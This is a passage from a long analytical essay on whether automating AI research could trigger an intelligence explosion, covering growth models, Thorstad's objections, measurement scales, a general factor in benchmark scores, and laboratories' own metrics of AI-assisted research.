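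A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times the progress, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people who had published papers in a field, and such data may be too rough to separate λ from β. With r still at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

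A larger uncertainty is how much of the past gain in efficiency depended on growth in computing power. One of Tadepalli's four sources reports experiments that retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. It attributes nearly all the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help mainly in large training runs. The remaining gain was about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 0.09 a year in logarithms rather than 0.92. At that rate, r would be only about 0.1, and a loop on fixed hardware would fade almost at once.

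*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a less discouraging explanation for the same finding. Companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them. Nobody has tested this, because the supply has never stopped growing.

### Three loops

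The derivation above holds C fixed, but AI systems could also improve chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI raises A by finding better algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, robots build more factories and more chips. The last two loops raise C.

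| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new chips into use | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold, or 10¹⁴-fold using all the sun's energy |

The probabilities are the researchers' judgements, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, even if nobody discovers anything. Any improvement in the robots then makes the loop accelerate, unless raw materials become too scarce.

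Loops can also produce singular growth together when each would fade alone. In the earlier case with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the software loop fades. But if better AI also leads to more computing power, so that C rises as A^0.2, then research labour rises as A^1.2 and L^λ rises as A^0.6, which exactly offsets β. If C rises as any higher power of A, growth is singular.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the general condition for explosive growth across many connected areas of research. They add a feedback loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

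### A labour explosion

When A is defined as efficiency, every AI system in the standard model could think exactly as well as the first one. The amount of research labour still grows, so Ord says the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

In terms of the four kinds of improvement, better efficiency lets the same chips run more copies or, sometimes, faster ones. Stepping on toes reduces only the gains from more copies. If all the gain went into speed, research would speed up in proportion to A instead of A^λ. With β = 0.6, each doubling would then take 24% less time than the last, instead of 7% more. The same improvement in software could thus produce an explosion if developers used it for speed, but slowing growth if they used it for copies. However, a method that halves the cost of running a model doesn't necessarily halve the model's response time.

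Ord regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because at every stage the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably combine the two. This is reasonable, since an extra option can't make the best plan worse. But the labour explosion is a lower bound only if the labour model is right about labour, and that is doubtful in two ways.

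The model assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If some discoveries are beyond any number of such students, a labour explosion would stall once the easier ones had been made, and the equation would predict too much progress.

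The derivation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. In Tadepalli's own model, people still have to do some tasks. An explosion then requires returns above 1 on both efficiency, which supplies labour, and capability, the share of tasks that AI can do. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, though the second is even less certain, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. In 37% of Tadepalli's simulations, capability improves fast enough for an explosion but efficiency doesn't, and in 7% the reverse is true. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, so the quantity in the standard model may well determine whether an explosion happens.

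But this model doesn't capture quality either. Within each task, it treats doing the work brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. An AI system with better judgement than any human researcher about which directions to pursue would count only as more efficient. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges the difficulty. Better software can reduce the compute needed to run a model or to train one. If running a model takes less compute, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion, and L = C·A follows directly. If training takes less compute, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. The paper assumes that the effective number of researchers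 rises in proportion to training efficiency and calls this assumption potentially questionable. Most estimates of r come from training efficiency because that is where the data are, even though the derivation is more secure for running efficiency.

### Thorstad's objections to growth

Thorstad's criticism is about growth, not the concept of intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach the human level, but he rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

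Bostrom, one of the writers Thorstad criticizes, does put intelligence itself into the equation. He sets its rate of change equal to the design effort spent on improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one version of his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad finds Bostrom's examples of easy improvements plausible but thinks such improvements would not stay easy for long. The first computer emulation of a human brain, for instance, would probably be easy to speed up by simplifying it, but Bostrom concedes that such improvements may soon bring diminishing returns.

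Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

The growth models already include this effect, as Thorstad notes, because β represents it. In these models, falling productivity doesn't by itself stop acceleration, and one of Thorstad's own examples supports this. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Research effort must therefore have risen about eighteenfold to keep up the pace. Output doubled between 21 and 22 times while input doubled just over four times, which makes r about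 5. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report a similar figure for computing power per dollar, but add that r would be lower if the input were only thinking, because semiconductor research also used a lot of equipment.

The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. Thorstad points out that the parts of an algorithm that are hard to speed up limit the whole, just as sequential work limits what extra copies can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes the same kind of limit in a growth model. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI helps to improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient makes training as a whole just under twice as efficient. The paper considers "growth spurts" likely, in which AI progress speeds up for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't yet improve.

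Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that, in their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Thorstad doubts that it will spread that fast. His scepticism on this point seems justified, because there are no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

Thorstad also warns against extending a curve that fits the past. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

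Like Solomonoff, today's modellers don't expect growth to reach infinity, so the question is how much growth comes before their equations fail. Ord agrees with Thorstad that past growth can't settle this. He shows that whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen, so returns over a limited period can't confirm it or rule it out.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has usually produced linear improvements in performance at best. He cites a survey that found this in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

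Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill largely accept this relationship. They estimate that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about a thousand times as much effective computing (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). Their 10¹³-fold gain from software would therefore bring only about four such jumps, but the jumps could still speed up. In the example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, successive thousandfold gains take 7.5, 3.7, 1.9 and 0.9 years, while with β = 0.6 they take 14, 28, 56 and 111 years.

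The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Thorstad demands evidence that machines will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and the growth models provide none. The modellers ask whether years of AI progress could happen within months. Four jumps in quick succession would be enough, regardless of how many times more intelligent than people the machines became.

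### The same progress on different scales

Some of Thorstad's evidence for linear progress comes from ratings in chess and Go. Because these ratings are logarithmic, steady gains in them are exponential gains in the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, so a program that gains 40 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade. This doesn't affect his other examples unless their scores are also logarithmic.

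Chalmers recognised that taking logarithms can turn proportionate gains into shrinking ones. Hutter considers a change of scale with the opposite effect. If an intelligence score I can't exceed 1, then 1/(1 − I) still has no upper limit. Scores of 90%, 99% and 99.9% become 10, 100 and 1,000, as they do when we count tasks per mistake.

Suppose an AI system answers 90% of an exam's questions correctly and its score rises by one percentage point a year.

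| Year | Score, I | 1/(1 − I) | Base-10 logarithm of 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

The percentage rises in a straight line and stops at 100. On Hutter's scale, the same progress is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 10, though the only change that year is that the system stops making mistakes on this exam.

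Ord compares this to a distinction in physics. Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole became infinite at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that his choice of coordinates caused this. The infinity at the centre remains whatever coordinates are used. A singularity in some measure of AI ability may, like the infinity at the edge, disappear when researchers measure the ability another way.

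He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. In the table, 1/(1 − I) and its logarithm are similar. The logarithm rises only from 1 to 3 in the first 9.9 years, but it reaches infinity on the same date as 1/(1 − I). The percentage isn't similar to either. If growth is singular by one measure, it is singular by any similar measure, and on the same date. Researchers looking for a singularity therefore don't have to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

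Whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose a system's ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues. Ord gives this as an example of growth that is faster than any exponential but not singular. The logarithm of the same ability rises roughly as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth.

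The agreement is of limited use because it concerns what happens at infinity, which no real system reaches. In practice, researchers check whether the growth rate rises as ability rises, and the result depends on the scale even when the measures are similar. In the standard model with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the growth rate of A rises from the start. But if A starts at 2, say, the growth rate of its natural logarithm falls until A reaches about 22,000, and then rises. If two people watched the same system until A reached 1,000, one measuring A and the other its logarithm, they could correctly report opposite trends.

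Computational efficiency mostly avoids the problem because it has a natural scale. A program that does the same job with half the computing power is twice as efficient, and there is no obvious reason to use the logarithm of efficiency instead. This is a good reason to build a model around efficiency, but we can't conclude anything definite about intelligence from a singularity in efficiency.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes capability without an agreed scale for it. In its loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. On the paper's rough figures, progress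 accelerates if each point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort.

Suppose Epoch AI doubled all the numbers on its index. Doubling efficiency would then add nine points, but each point would have to add only about half as much to research effort. The condition for the algorithms to improve at an accelerating rate would stay the same, because capability is only an intermediate step and its units cancel out.

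The paper estimates that each point has actually raised productivity by at most about 9%. The estimate is based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. The 9% is an upper limit because the engineers probably overestimated their gain. By this calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to accelerate unless its inputs grow.

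The units don't cancel in the condition for capability itself to accelerate. That condition has an extra term, which depends on whether capability is measured by the index or by its exponential. The choice of scale therefore matters for a claim that *intelligence* runs away, though not for a claim that the loop does.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

One of the most widely used measures of AI ability has no upper limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli reports that the longest horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023.

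According to Ord, a system with an infinite horizon could do tasks like those in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. The test consists mainly of routine professional work on a computer, and its longest tasks take people about 16 hours. A system with an infinite horizon might still be unable to learn continually, learn from a few examples or think creatively. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing. Ord adds that the horizon measures a duration, not a speed, so a longer horizon gives no particular reason to expect a shorter generation time.

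Tadepalli uses the horizon more modestly, to estimate the share of AI research that AI systems can do. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none above it, and it uses the lengths of METR's own tasks to estimate how research work is spread between short and long tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do, though the figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 73%. At 60%, if people now had to do 40% of all the work, their share would fall to 16% after one doubling, 6.5% after two and 2.6% after three.

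The horizon and the share automated aren't similar measures in Ord's sense, because the horizon can grow forever while the share stops at 100%. Near that limit, a small increase in the share can have a large effect on research. Suppose that every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions and that AI labour is unlimited. When AI can do 90% of the work, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and complete ten times as many projects. At 99% they can complete 100 times as many, and at 99.9%, 1,000 times as many.

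Hutter's formula gives these same numbers for the same percentages. In the exam, stretching the scale made an ordinary improvement look like an explosion. Here the stretched scale is the right one because it measures how much research gets done, and the amount of research drives the loop. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly replace one another, which makes the effect of the last few per cent even larger.

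The weak point is the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. An experienced person might take ten minutes to decide which of two research directions to pursue, but a system that completes month-long programming projects could still be unable to make that decision. If such decisions made up 2% of the work and AI never learned to make them, the automated share would stop at 98% however long the horizon grew. In the simple case above, people could then never complete more than 50 times as many projects as they do now.

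## Whether AI abilities rise together

If AI systems get better at coding but not at choosing research directions, they will still need people to choose what to research. Since 1904, psychologists have studied a similar question about whether human abilities go together. That year, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. AI researchers now apply his methods to machines.

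### The general factor in people

Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g (for general intelligence), lay behind the positive correlations between mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that researchers have found these correlations consistently across populations. When different teams construct their tests independently, the versions of g they extract correlate at more than 0.95. A person's g also predicts their education, job performance and health.

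To extract g, a researcher first rescales the tests so that they all have the same average and the same spread. The next step is to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variation shows how much one number can tell us about the whole set of scores. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

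(1 + (k − 1)·r) / k.

Ten unrelated tests give a share of 10%, while ten tests with correlations of 0.4 give 46%. In human data, the share is typically between 40% and 60%. Factor analysis is closely related to this method. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, it separates the variation that tests have in common from the variation specific to each test, so the two methods' percentages don't mean quite the same thing.

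A large first component doesn't prove that people have one underlying ability. Whenever all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight, whatever the cause. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that overlap between tests could be enough to produce positive correlations. If people have 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 skills. Their correlation will be about 0.5, and the first component of ten such tests will capture about 55% of the variation. That is well within the human range, even though nobody in this example has a general ability. Positive correlations could also arise because abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well picks up more vocabulary.

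Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity that few people dispute, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Psychological g would support the argument for an intelligence explosion much more strongly, because raising that capacity would raise every ability that depends on it.

Abilities might not rise together in machines as they tend to in people. People have similar brains, and a childhood illness or a good school can affect many of their abilities at once. AI systems can be built in very different ways for very different jobs. AlphaGo, for example, mastered the board game Go but could do nothing else.

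A correlation between abilities also doesn't show that improving one would improve the others. Tall people tend to have long arms and large feet, but an operation to lengthen someone's arms wouldn't enlarge their feet. The argument for the loop depends on what happens to an AI system's other abilities when somebody improves one of them.

### One factor in the benchmark scores

The regularity is, if anything, stronger among today's language models than among people. Researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test. Krakauer did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 varied tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark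 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* report similar analyses of other collections.

| Analysis | What the first factor or component explains | Evidence of further factors |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 90% of the variation | None that passes the usual threshold |
| Kearns | 72% of the variation the tasks share | Five factors in all |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Almost 70% of the variation | Up to three in all |
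| Epoch AI | About half of the variation | A second of borderline significance |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because using fewer tests tends to give a higher percentage. But the results broadly agree, and larger samples support them. Krakauer cites a 2024 analysis of 591 models in which one factor explained 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

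In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on a coding test therefore predicts its score on a test in another subject nearly as well as it predicts its score on another coding test. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 models, that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise. Random noise makes correlations look weaker than they are, so the true correlations may be higher.

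*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds that the factor explains almost all the differences between models on two broad collections of mixed tasks, and the smallest share on tests of mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions. Mathematics matters here because it is one of the main subjects in which developers can check answers automatically.

Researchers don't agree on what the second factor is. In Krakauer's data, it accounts for 7% of the variation and separates school arithmetic and short programming exercises from competition mathematics and advanced science. Models score high on Epoch AI's second component if they are relatively good at operating a computer and relatively weak at vision or very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while OpenAI's GPT-5 is at the other end. So this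 component may reflect Anthropic's priorities as much as any natural division between abilities.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between tests then turn negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides specialised abilities, but the average is weak evidence for that because the method almost guarantees it. The first component weights the five tests nearly equally, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above average on some tests must then be below average on others, and with five tests the average correlation has to be close to −0.25.

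The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science are still positively correlated (0.59), as are arithmetic and programming (0.53), but arithmetic and advanced science are negatively correlated (−0.80). With only 19 models, though, even these figures could change a good deal.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain than the rise. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. When he added models one at a time instead of splitting them by period, the share stayed above 90%.

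### What could produce the factor

The simplest explanation for these correlations is that newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Krakauer found that a model's release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of his five benchmarks. When he removed that trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. So among models released at the same time, those that are better at one thing still tend to be better at the others.

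Model size is another possible common cause. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once he controlled for the number of parameters in each model. The number of parameters is a crude measure of training, because developers can train a small model on far more text than a large one. Differences in training compute could therefore explain some of the remaining correlation.

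Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When he added size to the statistical model, he got two large factors instead of one dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But he also made a second change to the original model, stretching the scores near the top and bottom of each task's range. When he made only that change, he again got two large factors, explaining 41% and 37%. So most of the difference seems to come from stretching the scores rather than from including size. The two factors may also be correlated, which would allow for a general factor above them. Psychologists commonly describe human abilities this way, with g at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it.

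Shared training data is harder to remove because language models all learn from much the same internet text. Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge a new model, and they work to raise those scores.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent and each takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Suppose a company has separate teams improving its model at law, medicine and programming. If all three teams make steady progress, the scores in the three subjects will be almost perfectly correlated, even though the law team's work doesn't improve the model at medicine.

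A factor with a common cause still helps the explosion argument if the loop acts on that cause. If AI researchers discover how to train models with half the computing power, the effect would be much like doubling the computing power, and would probably improve most abilities together. If they discover a better way to train models on programming exercises, other abilities may not improve, however strong the correlations were before. We can't predict from benchmark scores which of these will happen, because the scores reflect only what developers have chosen to do so far.

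Epoch AI sees the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests that we are in the contingent world, where abilities can keep rising together only while somebody pays to improve each one.

### Strong correlations and uneven profiles

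AI systems can share a general factor and still be much better at some subjects than others, because the analysis sets every test's average to zero before it starts. If three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 in vision, the correlation is perfect, because each 15-point rise in mathematics comes with a 5-point rise in vision. Yet all three models are poor at vision, and the gap between their two scores grows from 50 points for the weakest model to 70 for the strongest.

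Researchers can see such gaps only by comparing models with something other than each other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them with people. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at them. It divides human ability into ten areas, following a standard theory in psychology, and gives each area ten points.

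| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

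Seven of the ten abilities rose between the two models, by one to seven points, and the other three didn't change. The total score more than doubled, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores for only these two models, so the results are well over a year behind current systems.

The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights let a high score for speed make up for having no long-term memory, and doubts that anyone would call such a system generally intelligent. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes comparing AI with people one ability at a time, which avoids some of this difficulty as long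 as the results aren't added up.

Even an ability with a single name can turn out to be several. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) gave models tests designed for people. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning. By contrast, GPT-5 scored four points out of ten for working memory on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, probably because that test also covers memory for sounds, images and long videos, and models do best with text.

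Haznitrama and colleagues compared text and image versions of the same three tests. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one. GPT-5 could see a record of its earlier moves, so it didn't have to remember them. It scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when it also had text, although the text added no information about the state of the game. People do better with images on a test of visual patterns. They average 81% with pictures, while nine volunteers scored about 44% when the patterns were written as symbols. So a model that scores low on an image test may have misread the images rather than reasoned badly.

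### Coffee mugs and the Riemann hypothesis

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much of this unevenness remains. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. For one question, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on the variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

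The 73% is a share of the errors, and the best models made few. Their remaining mistakes cluster in vision, but this doesn't show that they usually fail to see what is in a picture. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the exam contains more of what those models found hard than everyday work does.

Even so, the contrast with AI's results in mathematics is striking. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. They also mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Hardly any mathematician could contribute to either. A single ranking of minds has no good place for a system that can do such work but fails to count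 mugs, which a child can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel had much this profile in mind when they called AI a strange intelligence.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar profile across more practical tests. In the article *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), 吴 (2026) lists its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. 吴 concludes that the model is very strong when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when tasks are long and their goals vague.

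That may be right, but these two numbers don't establish it. A student who gets 97% on a spelling test and 41% on a law exam isn't necessarily worse at law than at spelling, compared with other people. To compare the two abilities, we would need to know how skilled people do on both tests. Counting mugs is also a problem for the explanation, since the rules are clear and anybody can check the answer. Whether a task is checkable is at best one factor in how well AI does it.

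Some gaps in ability can close without any change to the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. A zero for long-term memory may therefore matter less than it appears to if the software around the model can store what it learns. Reynolds says that such arrangements fake persistence. Whether the memory is genuine makes little difference to the self-improvement loop, as long as the system can use what it learned last month.

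Whether a weakness slows the loop depends on the work. Research on language models consists largely of text and code, so poor vision may hardly affect it, but it would matter a great deal in surgery or for a robot in a chip factory. A loop could run quite well on abilities that models already have while AI improved less at these other kinds of work.

### From checkable tasks to the rest

Much recent AI training uses mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. Chalmers's tracking premise requires the abilities that matter to rise along with the one that drives the self-improvement loop. If that ability is programming, the premise holds only if training on checkable problems also makes AI better at work that a program can't check, such as advising a government or choosing a research topic.

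Improving one ability should help others at least somewhat. A model that learns to solve long problems may also learn to plan, notice its own mistakes and try another approach, which are useful for other tasks. But training that grades a model's answers rewards only what leads to a right answer, so a model could become excellent at writing code that passes tests without learning which programs are worth writing.

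A clean experiment would take two copies of one model and train one only on mathematics and code, and the other on an equal amount of something else. Blinded judges would then compare the two on tasks that have no answer key. Benchmark comparisons are a poor substitute because developers change many things between one model and the next. GPT-5 gained six points in mathematics over GPT-4 and four in reading and writing, but we can't tell from this whether the first gain contributed to the second.

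Many AI researchers expect the step from coding to research to be short. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a path on which AI systems first help with programming, then work more independently, and eventually make scientific discoveries. One said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. The sample also leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since 182 researchers received an invitation and some participants were recommended by others.

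The optimists can point to an example of substantial transfer in the history of language models. Epoch AI recalls that models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on a wide range of language tasks. But web text contains examples of nearly everything people write about, so it is much broader training data than mathematics and code.

Krakauer's figures offer only weak evidence that skill transfers between subjects. After he removed the general factor, the correlation between competition mathematics and advanced science was 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.13 among models from April to September 2024. It should not have fallen so far within months if skill in one subject reliably produced skill in the other. He suggests that developers had begun to specialise, though the samples are very small, so chance could also explain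 much of the drop. Both tests also have answer keys, so even a stable correlation between them would reveal little about work that can't be checked against one.

The other evidence against broad transfer is also indirect. The Claude models that Epoch AI examined were outstanding at operating computers but not at advanced mathematics. If practice doesn't carry over fully between two subjects with checkable answers, it seems optimistic to expect it to do so for subjects without checkable answers. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment is more direct evidence, because the models they tested without a scoring method became less efficient at research but could still do useful work. If the drop wasn't due to chance, the result suggests that transfer is partial.

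Partial transfer might not be enough. In the earlier invented example of coding ability and research judgement, coding ability could rise a hundredfold only if each doubling raised judgement by about 77%. When each doubling raised judgement by only 15%, coding ability soon levelled off. An experiment that finds some improvement in judgement would fit either case. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the size of the improvement, and they have no agreed scale for judgement.

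The loop could work without transfer between abilities if AI systems learned to train each ability separately. Progress already works this way in Epoch AI's contingent world, except that the AI systems would take over the labour. They could write exercises in law, then in medicine, and millions of copies might cover very many fields. They would still need a way to check whether the training had worked.

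Research judgement can be checked, but slowly, because somebody has to pursue both of two directions and compare the results to see which was better. A system can learn from thousands of such comparisons if each takes two days on one chip, but from only a few if each takes three months and a large part of a company's computing power. Judgement about AI research may therefore improve fastest in small experiments, where it matters least. For abilities such as political wisdom, the result may arrive decades later or never, and people may disagree about what it was.

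## What AI laboratories measure in their own research

AI companies already use their own systems to help build the next ones, so whether this loop is speeding up has become a practical question. Public tests measure what models can do, but not how much sooner a company finishes its next model by using them. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Only the companies have the data to measure how much time the models save them, and three published some of it in 2026.

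### Code per engineer

Anthropic's best-known measure is how much code its engineers ship. The Decoder reports that in the second quarter of 2026 they shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to production. Infobae reported in October that, according to a securities filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level and Claude wrote more than 90% of the code in September.

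If the two figures count code in the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold between one quarter and the next. Anthropic seems to think its research sped up much less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Code volume mostly reflects how many copies are at work and how fast they write. A given amount of code doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research. When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers ask for scripts and charts they would never have written themselves, and an agent may use 200 lines where a person would have used 50.

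People also have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new constraint at Anthropic. Suppose a team used to write 10 changes a day and could have reviewed 15. If it now writes 80 and reviews no faster, it writes eight times as many changes as before but can approve only 50% more.

### The share of research that Claude leads

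Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is closer to a measure of breadth, because it depends on how many kinds of work Claude can lead.

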